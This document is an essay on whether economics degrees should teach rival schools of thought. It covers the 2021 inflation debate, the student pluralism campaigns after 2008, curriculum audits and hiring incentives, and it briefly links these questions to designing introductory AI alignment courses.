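# Teaching rival schools of economic thought, and what it suggests for AI alignment courses

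## What schools of economic thought are and how economics is usually taught

Economists disagree about the foundations of their subject, such as what to assume about people and how far markets correct themselves. Most economics departments start beginners on one approach rather than on these disagreements, and many teach little else. Since the 1970s, some economists and, periodically, many students have argued that this is a mistake.

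Courses in AI alignment (research on making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend) face the same choice. Alignment researchers follow several research agendas, each with its own view of the problem and of which results would count as progress. Whoever designs an introductory course must decide how many of these agendas to teach to people who cannot yet do research.

### Schools, the mainstream and the heterodox

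A school of thought in economics is a tradition with its own starting assumptions, questions and methods. Denis (2013), in *Pluralism in Economics Education*, lists nearly twenty, from monetarists to Buddhist economists, and acknowledges that not everyone agrees with how he sorts them. The table lists the schools that come up most in arguments about teaching.

| School | Where it starts |
|---|---|
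| New Keynesian | Households and firms optimise, but prices and wages adjust slowly, so a fall in spending costs output and jobs for a while |
| Post-Keynesian | Spending governs output in the long run as well as the short; banks create money when they lend; nobody can put reliable odds on the future |
| Marxian | Some people own the means of production and others must work for them; profits and crises grow out of that relation |
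| Austrian | Individuals act on scattered, partial knowledge, and prices coordinate them; central-bank credit distorts those prices |
| Institutionalist | Habits, laws and organisations shape what people do, and they change over time |
| Feminist | Unpaid care and housework are part of the economy, and gender affects who does them and who gets paid |
| Ecological | The economy sits inside a finite natural world and depends on it |

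Neoclassical economics, the core of most textbooks, explains outcomes as the result of individuals and firms optimising under constraints, in markets that tend to equilibrium. Mainstream economics is whatever the leading departments and journals teach and publish at a given time, so the term describes a position in the profession rather than a body of ideas. *Neoclassical, mainstream, orthodox, and heterodox economics* (Dequech, 2007) defines it by prestige and influence. New Keynesians are mainstream by this definition, and so are many behavioural economists, who study how people depart from textbook rationality.

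*David Colander* (Mearman, 2025) reviews the work of an American economist who insisted on this distinction. In 2000 Colander declared neoclassical economics dead. By neoclassical economics he meant a theory in which far-sighted, rational individuals weigh small gains against small losses, and a price system brings all their plans into balance at once. In his view this had stopped being the basis of cutting-edge research around the 1940s, though it was still taught. Four years later, he, Richard Holt and Barkley Rosser described a mainstream that was united by a commitment to building models and whose leading edge included laboratory experiments, psychology and computer simulations of many unlike agents. They thought the profession's elite was fairly open to new ideas but "quite closed minded when it comes to alternative methodologies".

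Others see less change. Mearman cites Frank Stilwell, an Australian political economist, who says neoclassical principles still pull on the mainstream "rather like a gravitational force". Behavioural economics fits neither view neatly, because it documents what people actually do but often measures it against the perfectly rational agent of the older theory. This disagreement has limited bearing on what to teach, because Colander and his critics agree that neoclassical ideas survive in the classroom, where beginners first learn the subject.

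Heterodox economics is a collective name for the schools outside the mainstream. The Association for Heterodox Economics traces one early use to Allan Gruchy, who in 1987 applied the term to institutional, Marxian and post-Keynesian theory. By the 1990s writers needed a word that also covered Austrians, feminists and others. The label describes these economists' position in the profession much more than their beliefs, since an Austrian and a Marxian will disagree with each other at least as much as either does with a New Keynesian. Heterodox economists dislike the suggestion that they share only a rejection of the mainstream. In interviews with Mearman and two colleagues, leading heterodox economists said they were defined by realism, attention to power and a liking for plurality. These commonalities are real but too loose to form a theory one could teach.

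### Paradigms and the missing yardstick

Writers on economics teaching often call the rival schools paradigms. The word in this sense comes from *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) by Thomas Kuhn, a physicist turned historian of science. Kuhn used it in two ways, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*. In the broad sense, a paradigm is everything a scientific community shares, including its theories, instruments, values and picture of what the world contains. In the narrow sense, it is an exemplar, a solved problem that later researchers copy. Newton's *Principia* contains several. Researchers get ideas for new puzzles and methods for solving them from an exemplar, and they judge a proposed solution by how closely it resembles the exemplar.

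That last use causes problems when two paradigms compete. If each camp judges solutions by their likeness to its own exemplars, the camps have no common measure, and Kuhn called such paradigms incommensurable. In the seventeenth century, many readers thought Newton's account of gravity was a poor one because he gave no mechanism by which distant bodies attract each other. Physicists' standards changed once Newton's theory was established. They did not fault Coulomb's law of electrical attraction for lacking a mechanism, and they counted its resemblance to Newton's law in its favour. Kuhn did think that scientists share some broad criteria, such as accuracy, simplicity and fruitfulness for further research, but they can disagree about what each criterion requires and how to weigh them against each other.

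The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Incommensurability of Scientific Theories* stresses that Kuhn insisted incommensurable theories can still be compared. He took the term from geometry. No unit, however small, measures both the side and the diagonal of a square exactly, but anyone can see that the diagonal is longer.

Kuhn's account of science offers some support to both sides of the teaching question. He described young sciences as having many competing schools, which argue over fundamentals and make little progress together. Progress speeds up when one school solves a shared problem so impressively that the others lose their followers. Scientific training then instils commitment to the winning paradigm. Kuhn thought successful routine research required this commitment, which gives defenders of the one-approach degree a strong argument.

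But the argument assumes that one school has won. Decker (2025), in *The Project of Pluralism*, describes the history of economics as a series of shifts, with neoclassical theory displacing the classical economists from the 1870s, Keynes's ideas rising in the 1930s, and neoclassical approaches regaining their dominance in the 1970s. He ties each shift to the politics of its time more than to any solved puzzle, and the losing schools survived each one. Denis goes further, arguing that neoclassical economists have never properly answered Marx on labour as the source of value, Keynes on total spending or Hayek on how societies evolve. In his view, they simply forgot these ideas, whereas chemists refuted phlogiston. This is too strong, at least for Marx, because Paul Samuelson, a prominent neoclassical economist, wrote at length against the labour theory of value. Still, a student who never hears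 of the theory will not learn what is wrong with it. Kuhn was also thinking mainly of natural sciences in which one paradigm replaces another, so his scheme only roughly fits schools that coexist for a century.

### One rise in inflation, three explanations

Prices began to climb quickly in many countries in 2021. By early 2022 American consumer prices were 7.5 per cent higher than a year before, the fastest rise since 1982. Economists from the New Keynesian, post-Keynesian and Austrian schools would each explain the inflation differently.

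The New Keynesian starts from firms that set prices and cannot change them all the time. A firm that will be stuck with today's price for a while looks at its costs now and at what it expects other prices to do. Added up over all firms, this gives the New Keynesian Phillips curve:

πₜ = β Eₜ[πₜ₊₁] + κ xₜ

Here πₜ is current inflation, Eₜ[πₜ₊₁] is the inflation people expect next period, and xₜ is the gap between actual output and what the economy can sustain. β is slightly below one and discounts the future, and κ is larger when firms revise their prices more often. In the summary by Forum New Economy, a Berlin platform for economic debate, firms use their pricing power to raise prices when the economy runs close to its limits or when something like energy makes extra production more expensive. The central bank can respond by raising interest rates, so that households and firms borrow and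 spend less, which lowers x and therefore inflation. If people trust the bank, it will also keep expected inflation down.

A post-Keynesian begins with who gets what. Dabrowski and Hein (2025), in *Endogenous money and inflation*, set out a model for undergraduates in which inflation comes from claims on income that add up to more than the income there is. Since banks create money in response to demand for loans, they reason, growth in the money supply cannot be the underlying cause. In their simplified economy labour is the only variable input, and firms set the price p as a mark-up m over labour cost per unit:

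p = (1 + m) w / y

with w the money wage and y the output per worker. It follows that workers receive a share 1/(1 + m) of output. To take an invented case, a mark-up of 50 per cent leaves workers two thirds of what they produce. Suppose they aim for 70 per cent. The two claims now come to a little over 103 per cent of output, and both cannot succeed. Workers win higher wages, firms raise prices to restore the mark-up, workers find their wages worth less and bargain again. If either side accepted the loss, prices would rise once and stop.

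Dabrowski and Hein argue that inflation can have many triggers, including more expensive imports, higher taxes, stronger unions and weaker competition between firms. Lecture slides by Hein (2023) summarise Isabella Weber and Evan Wasner's three-stage account of the recent inflation: prices jump in a few sectors that supply everyone else, firms further down the chain raise prices to protect their margins, and workers then try to recover what they have lost. Higher interest rates therefore look like a doubtful remedy. They can cool demand, but interest is also a claim on income, and Dabrowski and Hein count a rise in it among the possible triggers. In a working paper from the same year, Hein (2023) recommends incomes policy, meaning bargains over wages and prices that moderate the conflict directly, together with low long-term real interest rates and a larger role for government budgets.

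Austrian economists also put money at the centre, but not in the same way as Milton Friedman's monetarism. An article from the Mises Institute, an American organisation that promotes Austrian economics, denies any fixed relation between the quantity of money and consumer prices. It argues that the effect depends on where new money goes. In the 1920s much of it went into shares and Florida land. Between 1995 and 2015 the American money supply tripled while consumer prices rose fairly slowly, and the article connects the easy money of those years with the housing bubble. After 2020 the Federal Reserve created money faster, and the government ran large deficits and sent cheques to households. Lockdowns closed many of the services people would have spent this money on, so it went into goods. New money also redistributes wealth because it reaches some people and markets before others, which Austrians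 call the Cantillon effect.

An Austrian would therefore stop the monetary expansion and the deficits it accommodates, and many in the school would end central banks' control of money altogether. They expect this to be painful because, in Austrian business cycle theory, artificially low interest rates draw investment into projects that are profitable only while credit stays cheap, and a recession eliminates those projects. The Mises Institute (2021) applied this theory to the Federal Reserve's policy since 2020.

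New Keynesians and post-Keynesians disagree about interest rates, and one can at least imagine evidence that would bear on the dispute. New Keynesians expect higher rates to bring inflation down by reducing spending, while post-Keynesians expect higher costs for firms to offset part of that effect. The Austrian claim is harder to compare with the other two, and it is about as close as economics comes to Kuhn's case of rival theories with no shared standard for judging them. If new money can go into shares or houses as easily as into groceries, a rise in the money supply is compatible with both high and low inflation. A New Keynesian will say that this predicts nothing. An Austrian will reply that human action does not follow fixed ratios, and that a theory which assumed it did would be worse.

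The schools still share some ideas. Olivier Blanchard, a leading New Keynesian and former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, argued on Twitter that inflation fundamentally results from a conflict between workers, firms and taxpayers. Dabrowski and Hein use a rate of employment at which inflation is stable, and they acknowledge that it resembles a standard mainstream concept. However, they treat it as a range that shifts with demand, while the mainstream model has a single rate.

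### The standard degree

A student on an ordinary economics degree will probably hear the New Keynesian explanation but may never hear the other two. In Britain, Denis writes, undergraduates typically spend two years on microeconomics, which studies households, firms and single markets, and macroeconomics, which studies output, employment and inflation in the economy as a whole. They also study mathematics and statistics. In their final year they choose options such as labour, health or financial economics, which mostly apply the same core to a new topic. Denis compares the attitude behind this to that of engineering, where students must master a common technical basis before any controversy is worth their time. When he taught an optional third-year course on the history of economic thought, none of the dozen students present had heard of Hayek, the best-known Austrian economist of the twentieth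 century and a Nobel laureate.

Curriculum audits, which count how much of a degree goes to each theory, method or topic, suggest that Britain is typical. Rethinking Economics NL's *Summary of curriculum studies* reports an audit by Jatteau and Egerer (2017) of bachelor's degrees in 13 countries. On average, microeconomics, macroeconomics and mathematics together took 40.4 per cent of study time. Reflective courses, such as the history of economic thought or the philosophy of science, took 2.4 per cent, and courses on economic history and economic problems took 4.2 per cent. Top-ranked American and European degrees share a similar core and differ more in their electives. These findings need some caution because Rethinking Economics is a student movement that campaigns for change, and Jatteau and Egerer worked with a student network that does the same. Audits of course descriptions also miss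 rival theories taught within standard courses, such as three weeks on Marx in macroeconomics, though such teaching could not close the gap between 40 per cent and 2 per cent.

When Mabel Newcomer surveyed American economics programmes in 1950, she found that they varied a good deal between universities and had no division between microeconomics and macroeconomics. Statistics was a standard requirement, but mathematics and econometrics (the statistical testing of economic models) were not. More than half of the universities offered courses in subjects such as labour problems, money and banking, corporations, business cycles, economic history and the history of economics. Programmes converged over the following decades, and econometrics displaced many of the historical and applied courses, especially from the 1980s. German degrees moved towards the American structure and came to rely heavily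 on American textbooks.

Why they converged is disputed. Decker favours Arne Heise's explanation, which points to a small number of elite American universities that train a large share of the world's economics professors, provide the model for curricula elsewhere and employ the gatekeepers of the main journals. A mainstream economist might answer that departments settled on the same core because it worked. Either explanation would produce a uniform curriculum, so the audits cannot show which is right. Economists of several persuasions do see a drawback in uniformity. The Economics Network's *The Handbook for Economics Lecturers* cites a 2004 complaint by William Becker that undergraduate teaching had fallen behind economic research, which suggests that students were missing much of the newer mainstream as well as the heterodox schools.

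Protests against the standard economics degree are nearly as old as the degree. In the 1970s students and dissident lecturers at the University of Sydney campaigned for courses in political economy, which the university began to offer in 1975. In 1992 the *American Economic Review*, one of the profession's leading journals, carried a plea for pluralism signed by 44 economists. In 2000 French students published an open letter against teaching they called "autistic", meaning cut off from reality. Campaigners have since dropped the word as demeaning to autistic people. The students asked their professors to teach economics through its controversies. Their protest spread to other countries well before the financial crisis, which gave later campaigners, including those behind a 2014 open letter, a much larger audience.

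## The student campaigns after 2008 and what they changed

The French protest of 2000 faded, as student protests tend to once their organisers graduate. The financial crisis gave the next generation of students a more specific complaint. Stockhammer and Yilmaz, two economists sympathetic to the movement, point out in their history of it, *Alternative economics*, that mainstream macroeconomists gave no warning of the recession. A few heterodox economists, including Steve Keen and Wynne Godley, had worried publicly about household debt and house prices from as early as 2003. The standard macroeconomic models of the time treated slumps as the result of outside shocks and gave debt and speculation almost no role, so students could read about bank panics in the newspaper and then attend lectures that left them out. Research economists did have models of bank runs, the best known being Douglas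 Diamond and Philip Dybvig's from 1983, so the omission was greater in teaching than in research.

### From a walkout to an open letter

French students formed a group called PEPS-Économie in 2009. The best-remembered protest was in 2011, when about seventy Harvard students walked out of Gregory Mankiw's introductory economics course. According to a Guardian report that Mother Jones reprinted in February 2026, they objected that the course taught a "specific and limited view" of economics that helped to perpetuate inequality. Stockhammer and Yilmaz add that the students acted in solidarity with the Occupy movement and thought the course favoured conservative policies. Their complaint was more about political slant than about schools of thought. The European campaigns that followed made more specific demands.

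At the University of Manchester, students founded the Post-Crash Economics Society. They asked for modules on heterodox approaches and for teaching more closely linked to real events and other social sciences, but the university turned them down. The society then ran its own non-credit evening course, "Bubbles, Panics and Crashes", on heterodox theories of crisis and the history of financial crises. It also invited post-Keynesian, Marxist, institutionalist, Austrian, feminist and ecological economists to give public lectures, and in May 2014 it published a report on the Manchester curriculum that proposed new modules. The society wanted to change what everyone studied, and a non-credit evening course mostly reaches students who are already interested.

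Accounts differ on when Rethinking Economics, the best known of the student networks, began. Cathcart and Nelson (2024), in *Is Economics Education Fit for the 21st Century?*, a report for the network, give the year as 2012. The Guardian report puts the first meeting at the London School of Economics in early 2013, although Yuan Yang, one of the founders and now a Labour MP, remembers it as coming just after final exams, which suggests summer. Stockhammer and Yilmaz trace the name to a reading group that students at Tübingen in Germany started in 2011 and to conferences they held in 2012 and 2013. The dates are compatible if the name came from Tübingen and the international network grew up around it over the next two years. By 2024 the network had more than 100 groups in 30 countries. Ha-Joon Chang, an economist who helped at the London meeting, says earlier student movements died out because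 students left without passing on what they knew, and he credits the network with setting up ways for each cohort to do so.

On 5 May 2014 the International Student Initiative for Pluralism in Economics (ISIPE) published an open letter. The number of signatories differs between copies. The World Economics Association's *An international student call for pluralism in economics* has the launch text, with 42 associations from 19 countries. The version on the coalition's own site, ISIPE's *An international student call for pluralism in economics*, has the same date but gives over 65 associations from over 30 countries. Evidently more groups joined and someone updated the opening paragraph, but the list at the foot names only 46 different groups, 14 of them German. In a statement for the first anniversary, ISIPE (2015) claimed 82 member groups and said the coalition had started with 65, which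 is the later figure rather than the original 42. None of these totals shows how many students supported the letter, because a national network and a small university society each count once.

### What the open letter asked for

The students called for three kinds of pluralism. The first, theoretical pluralism, meant teaching a wider range of schools of thought. The letter lists the classical, post-Keynesian, institutional, ecological, feminist, Marxist and Austrian traditions as largely excluded from degrees, and the students wanted "balanced exposure" to these alongside the usual neoclassical approaches. They said they had no objection to the particulars of any tradition and that pluralism did not mean choosing sides. Under the same heading, they asked for core courses in the philosophy of economics, the history of economic thought and economic history, so that students could see where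 each theory came from.

They supported this demand by comparing economics with other subjects, writing that nobody would take seriously a psychology degree that covered only Freud or a politics degree that covered only state socialism. But psychologists moved Freud out of the centre of their subject because most of them came to think the evidence was against him, and a mainstream economist would say that economics did the same with Marx. *Is UK economics teaching changing?* (Mearman, Guizzo and Berger, 2018) cites Edward Fullbrook's related argument that natural scientists move comfortably between quantum mechanics and general relativity although the two seem incompatible. They do, but physicists mostly use the two theories for different phenomena, while post-Keynesians and Austrians offer competing explanations of the same inflation. Politics and sociology are better comparisons because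 both have survived as subjects while teaching students rival accounts of the same events.

Methodological pluralism concerns the tools economists use. The students accepted that mathematics and statistics are crucial, but complained that courses drill quantitative methods without discussing whether to use them, which assumptions to choose and how far the results apply. They also wanted to be taught some qualitative methods, such as interviews and observation, which they thought would help with questions about institutions and culture. Interdisciplinary pluralism means contact with the other social sciences and the humanities. The campaigners argued that students cannot properly discuss an economic policy without understanding its social effects and moral implications.

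A department can meet any one of these demands without the others. It could bring in an anthropologist and teach interviewing but still explain every market with a single theory. It could also teach Marx, Keynes and Hayek entirely through algebra. Only theoretical pluralism requires teaching rival schools, and some reforms that campaigners later counted as victories were mainly interdisciplinary.

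The letter is vaguer about how to achieve this. The students admitted that they had no perfect answer and expected practice to vary from place to place. They suggested hiring teachers and researchers who would bring different theories and methods, writing new teaching materials, and setting up formal collaborations between departments or special departments for mixed degrees. They did not specify how many schools a student should meet, how much time each should get, or whether this should happen in the first year or the last. "Balanced" could mean equal time for eight traditions, or a neoclassical core with serious attention to two others. A coalition of dozens of groups probably could not have agreed on anything more precise, but a department that wanted to comply would have had to work out most of the details itself.

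The fullest statement of the campaigners' case is *The Econocracy* (2016), a bestseller by Joe Earle, Cahal Moran and Zach Ward-Perkins, who had helped to found the Manchester society. According to Rethinking Economics NL's summary, the book argues that in an "econocracy", where improving the economy has become the main purpose of politics, everyone has a stake in how a small group of economic experts is trained. The three graduates examined course outlines and exam papers from British undergraduate degrees and concluded that students were learning to reproduce neoclassical theory without questioning it, which they called indoctrination. They wanted a liberal education that teaches people to judge for themselves, with several theories, more evidence and more real-world problems. They also wanted the public to have a greater say in economic policy.

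Exam papers are good evidence of how economics is taught, and better than course outlines, because students study for the exam and the questions show whether they must evaluate a theory or only apply it. But exam papers can't support the charge of "indoctrination", because a student can learn to solve a model without believing it, as plenty of the campaigners evidently had.

### Counting what students learn

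Departments could dismiss individual students' complaints as anecdotes, so the campaigners set out to produce numbers. For a curriculum audit, they collected the published descriptions of every course in a degree and chose a set of categories, which could be types of course, schools of thought or topics. They read each description, decided which categories it fitted, and added up the results, often weighting each course by its credits. People could disagree mainly about the choice of categories and which courses belonged in them.

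PEPS-Économie developed the first version of the curriculum study. Its members reviewed the economics curricula of all fifty French universities without funding, using their own computers and free time (*From terrible to terrific undergraduate economics curricula*, 2015). ISIPE groups abroad copied the method, and nine countries had joined by May 2015. The project became Arthur Jatteau and Elsa Egerer's international study, which covered 13 countries in 2017. *Maths, macro, micro* (Jatteau and Egerer 2022), the peer-reviewed version, covers 14.

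Dutch campaigners were more ambitious and coded the theories taught in the courses. Rethinking Economics NL's *Theoretical approaches*, part of a 2018 audit of nine bachelor's programmes, estimated how much of the theory teaching followed each school. In Britain, Cathcart and Nelson coded the modules that 20 universities offered in 2023–24, which comprised 480 theory modules and 134 technical ones. They marked each module yes or no for each theory and topic, with yes meaning that at least a fifth of the module dealt with it.

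| Audit | What the coders measured | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Jatteau and Egerer, 13 countries, 2017 | Share of study time by type of course | 40.4% microeconomics, macroeconomics and mathematics; 2.4% reflective courses |
| Rethinking Economics NL, 9 programmes, 2018 | Share of credits in economic theory by school | About 86% neoclassical, 4% behavioural, 0 to 2% for each other school |
| Cathcart and Nelson, 20 universities, 2024 | Share of modules with at least a fifth of their content on a given theory or topic | 88.3% of theory modules include mainstream economics |

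Jatteau and Egerer's figures do not show which school a macroeconomics course follows. A department that taught macroeconomics entirely from Marx would get the same score as one that taught it from Mankiw's textbook.

The Dutch and British percentages are similar, but the Dutch 86 per cent is a share of teaching and the British 88.3 per cent is a share of modules. A module that divided its time equally between five schools, one of them mainstream, would count towards the British figure as much as a module that taught only the mainstream. Cathcart and Nelson's more informative finding is that 12 of the 20 universities teach no theory from outside the neoclassical approach in their compulsory modules, so their students can graduate without studying a rival school.

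Campaigners did the coding in every case. Erasmus Magazine's *The main problem is the one-sidedness of the economics curriculum* describes the Dutch auditors as Joris Tieleman, a co-founder of Rethinking Economics NL, and three like-minded colleagues. In Britain the network's staff worked with student researchers from ten of the universities. Cathcart and Nelson acknowledge writing "in anger", and they labelled their lowest category of universities "Dead and buried!". Jatteau told Times Higher Education that the international survey confirmed "our demands". The numbers may still be right, and a fair reader would be very unlikely to find that post-Keynesian economics dominates British degrees. But the coders had to make many judgement calls, and people who expect to find narrow courses may classify doubtful cases as narrow. The figures would be more convincing if someone with no stake in the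 result, or a sceptic, independently coded the same descriptions.

The nearest thing to an outside check is Wigstrom's (2016) review of British programmes for the Institute for New Economic Thinking. Wigstrom found that only two of twelve universities required a course that approached economics qualitatively, for example through its history or philosophy. The institute, which George Soros set up, is not a student campaign, but it is hardly neutral because it funds heterodox economists.

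The Dutch audit's result depends heavily on how broadly it defines neoclassical economics. The auditors included welfare and public economics, along with neo-Keynesian economics, which made up 11.6 per cent. They argued that all these branches assume rational, selfish, all-knowing individuals who trade voluntarily. That is a caricature of public economics, which is largely about compulsory taxes and people who know things the government does not. Counting the Keynesian branch as a separate school would lower the neoclassical share to about three quarters, which is still dominant. Under the auditors' definition, the share falls only slightly, from 91.4 per cent in the first year to 83.9 per cent in the third.

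More encouragingly, the same audit found that seven of the nine programmes required a course largely or entirely about the history of economic thought. About a third of theory courses treated a second approach at least briefly, and a tenth did so at length. Most Dutch students had therefore heard of other schools, though few had learned to use one.

Course descriptions are also weak evidence. Cathcart and Nelson acknowledge that a description can stay the same while a new lecturer changes the content, and that only classroom research would show how people teach. They left out dissertations, joint degrees (apart from Oxford's degree in philosophy, politics and economics) and optional modules from other departments, where an interested student might study Marx. The errors can run in both directions. A lecturer may discuss a rival school without listing it, but Cathcart and Nelson also gave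 modules credit for climate science whenever the description mentioned the climate crisis, generously assuming that the module taught the science too. Their choice of universities may also make British economics teaching look better than it is, because they considered departments' reputations for heterodoxy when choosing.

For anyone interested in schools of thought, the larger problem with the British audit is that its ranking is based mostly on topics. Cathcart and Nelson ranked universities on ten indicators, seven of which are topics: financial crises, basic needs, inequality of income and wealth, slavery and colonialism, economic history, ethics, and visions of how a future economy might work. The other three cover ecological economics, post-Keynesian economics, and Marxist and feminist economics together. A university's score is the share of its modules that meet each indicator, averaged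 across the ten. Greenwich came top with 29.5 per cent, SOAS in London followed with 20.9, and eight universities scored below 5.

A department could climb this ranking by adding mainstream modules on poverty and inequality, but not by teaching Austrian economics, which is not among the indicators. Cathcart and Nelson recognise part of this problem. They worry that lessons on financial crises will not draw students into the debates if the lecturer presents only one view. They also say they chose the indicators to reflect their network's strategic priorities. The ranking is therefore a better guide to how far a department shares those priorities than to how many theories its students learn.

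The Dutch audit now has a successor with a gentler tone, Rethinking Economics NL's *Dutch Economics Education Review 2024* (2024), which studies the ten economics bachelor's programmes at Dutch research universities. James Heckman, a Nobel laureate and a very mainstream economist, wrote the foreword. The reviewers say they are proud to highlight the many steps that departments have taken in recent years, and they list good practice as well as room for progress. Our New Economy published the review in October 2024, and Rethinking Economics NL's *How is your university performing?* encourages students to look up their own programme and use the findings to press for change. A head of department is probably more likely to listen to a reviewer who acknowledges improvements than to one who calls the department dead.

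### What departments changed

Not long after the open letter, Stockhammer and Yilmaz judged that the vast majority of departments had changed neither their teaching nor their hiring standards. The movement itself later reported more change. Sara Mahdi, who leads communications for Rethinking Economics, said in the Guardian report of February 2026 that since 2019 the movement had "supported and recorded" more than 80 campaign wins at universities in 35 countries, including 23 major curriculum reforms. She said tens of thousands of students were affected.

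These figures come from the campaigners, and "supported" leaves it unclear how many of the changes would have happened without the campaign. The changes also vary in size, from new core modules to complete redesigns of a degree. They average two or three per country over roughly seven years.

The report names several new degrees. Goldsmiths in London launched a course in politics, philosophy and economics in 2014, too early to be among the 80. The University of Lille started an interdisciplinary programme in 2020, and in 2023 Leiden University introduced a bachelor's degree in economics and society and a master's in public sector economics. New programmes give applicants more choice but change little for students on existing economics degrees. In South Africa, universities refused to alter their mainstream teaching, so student campaigners set up their own courses and events. Amaarah Garda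 of Rethinking Economics for Africa acknowledged that these do not reach everyone who studies economics.

Changes to existing degrees have been fewer, and some are small. Cathcart and Nelson credit the University of the West of England, Greenwich, Kingston and Northampton with significant reforms. In Istanbul, students at Bogazici University won a second-year course on the history of economic thought and economic history. Manchester announced a module on the history of economic thought for 2024–25, partly because of the Post-Crash Economics Society, and Oxford planned one on the philosophy of economics after a student campaign. But more than ten years after Manchester students began the best-known campaign in Britain, their successors rated the university "Stuck in the past", with a score of just over 5 per cent.

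Some departments also changed in ways the students had not asked for. The students had helped to persuade the profession that its teaching needed repair, but not that it should teach rival schools. In Chile, according to Rethinking Economics NL, most universities reformed their economics degrees after the crisis, cutting back micro- and macroeconomic theory and business courses to make room for the social sciences and humanities, but also for more quantitative methods. In Britain, a Bank of England conference in 2012 led to a discussion group of mostly mainstream employers and policymakers. The group wanted more economic history and more honesty about the limits of models, but it warned that a "heterodox approach should not be confused with pluralism". The CORE textbook, which many departments have since adopted, grew out of this discussion.

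### The British benchmark statement

The official description of a British economics degree has changed more than most of the degrees themselves. The Quality Assurance Agency (QAA), which advises universities on standards, publishes a benchmark statement for each subject, in which academics set out what a graduate should know and be able to do. Two members of Rethinking Economics, Joe Richards and Neil Lancastle, sat on the group that revised the economics statement in 2015. ISIPE claimed some credit for the changes, including one from "economic theory" to "economic theories".

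Mearman, Guizzo and Berger were less impressed by the new statement. They report that the chair had opened the discussions by declaring that "we are all pluralists now". The statement acknowledged that economists interpret the same events differently, but it mentioned no heterodox school and did not use the word "power". A department could comply by teaching two very similar interpretations from the same school. The statement also listed opportunity cost, equilibrium and marginal analysis as transferable skills, although these concepts belong to one approach.

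Andrew Mearman and Danielle Guizzo later joined the advisory group for the fifth edition of QAA's *Subject Benchmark Statement Economics* (2023). The statement now describes various interpretations as "sometimes fundamentally different". It still stresses historical and social context and the need for evidence, but now adds that students should study the economy "from a range of theoretical perspectives". Its definition of economics now includes power structures, and its key concepts include conflicts of interest and power. The group also observed that many institutions have adopted more pluralist teaching.

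These changes bring the statement much closer to the open letter, but a department can satisfy it without doing much. A graduate at the threshold level, the minimum for a degree, needs only an awareness that many economic problems "may admit of more than one approach". A typical graduate should be familiar with "some of the different approaches". The statement names no heterodox school, so a department can still comply by teaching two similar interpretations, though this loophole is narrower than before. Most of the key concepts, including opportunity cost, incentives, marginal reasoning and market failure, could appear in any standard textbook.

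The statement is also not binding. QAA describes it as a reference point rather than a regulatory requirement and says that it does not prescribe forms of analysis. It carries more official weight in Scotland and Wales than in England. Reformers can quote it in department meetings, but colleagues who disagree do not have to change their teaching. The British audit covered the academic year that began six months after the statement came out, too soon to tell whether it had any effect.

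### Why hiring decides what students learn

Changing an official document does not give a department anyone who can teach post-Keynesian economics. Mearman and colleagues stress that what students learn depends largely on what staff want to teach, and that departments choose staff mainly for their research. Journal rankings therefore shape undergraduate courses.

According to Stockhammer and Yilmaz, most leading economics journals do not publish work outside the mainstream framework of optimising individuals. Post-Keynesian, Marxian and feminist economists have their own journals, but publishing in them brings little recognition from the rest of the profession. Departments consider journal ratings when they hire and promote, and research funders often do too. In Britain, the government adds to the pressure by periodically grading each department's research and distributing money accordingly.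 Stockhammer and Yilmaz say that journal ratings directly inform these grades. Officially, the grading panels should judge the work itself, but a hiring department has to guess what a panel will like, and journal rank is an easy guide. Mearman and colleagues cite a 2013 study by Frederic Lee and others, which showed that research assessment had biased British hiring towards mainstream mathematical modellers.

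Suppose a department has one vacancy and two candidates. One has two articles in a leading mainstream journal, while the other has five in post-Keynesian journals and is the better teacher. Hiring the first will probably raise the department's research grade, and hiring the second probably won't. Even if the head of department would like students to hear a second point of view, the department would lose money and reputation by hiring the second candidate.

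Lecturers teach what they know. Cathcart and Nelson found that at Cambridge, the London School of Economics and the other universities in their second-highest category, only modules led by heterodox economists went outside the mainstream, and most of these were optional. Such modules can disappear when the lecturer retires. Stockhammer and Yilmaz note that many heterodox economists entered universities after the student protests of 1968 and were nearing retirement by the time of the open letter. Others had moved to departments of politics or sociology, where economics students are less likely to meet them. With fewer heterodox professors, presumably fewer doctoral students will train in their traditions and fewer heterodox candidates will apply for the next vacancy.

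A defender of the rankings could accept this account and still deny that it shows bias. If the leading journals reject heterodox papers because the papers are worse, hiring by journal rank is hiring on merit. The evidence on hiring doesn't rule this out, and the two sides can't settle it without agreeing on what counts as good economics, which is what they dispute. However, this defence only concerns research. A department that hires people for their research has not decided which theories its students should learn, so the students learn whichever ones the new staff happen to know. An economist who thinks post-Keynesian theory is mistaken might still want one colleague who can explain it properly.

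The barrier can sometimes be overcome. Greenwich and SOAS have built degrees around several schools, and the Society for Pluralist Economics in Vienna claims to have influenced both hiring and the choice of electives. Mainstream lecturers can also teach a school they do not belong to if they have good materials, which is presumably why the students included new textbooks among their remedies. But they had good reason to put hiring first. Students leave after three or four years, while a lecturer may stay for thirty, so if a campaign wins a new module but no permanent post, later students may have to campaign for the module again.

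## Which schools deserve class time

A department that decides to teach rival schools still has to choose which ones. Denis listed nearly twenty, and a student probably needs two or three weeks with a school to learn to use it, so a one-term course has room for about four. Its designer must be able to justify leaving out the rest. Critics of pluralist teaching doubt that anyone can do this well, for very different reasons. Some say that economics has no orthodoxy for the other schools to balance, while others say that it has one, which has already won out over the other schools.

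### Is there an orthodoxy to balance?

In the autumn of 2026 Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who had chaired Barack Obama's Council of Economic Advisers, wrote on X that "the fatal challenge to heterodox economics" is that there isn't an orthodox economics. He had made a narrower version of this argument before, in *Myth of the Macro Monolith*, where he calls the idea of a single way of doing macroeconomics a myth that suits both the guardians of elite journals and the critics who want a new economics altogether. He also counts the work of the Federal Reserve, the Congressional Budget Office, investment banks, think tanks and bloggers as macroeconomics, and he sees plenty of variety there.

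James Galbraith, an economist at the University of Texas, called the post a "half-truth" in a column shared in *Challenging mainstream economics* (Syll, 2026). He read it as a preemptive swipe at Isabella Weber's new book, *Anti-Fascist Economics*, which argues for price controls and public guarantees of essentials such as housing and energy. In *Econo-cops...and Robbers*, Jared Bernstein, who chaired the same council under Joe Biden, quotes a related post in which Furman calls heterodox economics "an avowedly political project" rather than an attempt to understand the world. That is a fair description of some heterodox books, perhaps including Weber's, which has an openly political title, but it is a much less accurate description of the claim that banks create money when they lend.

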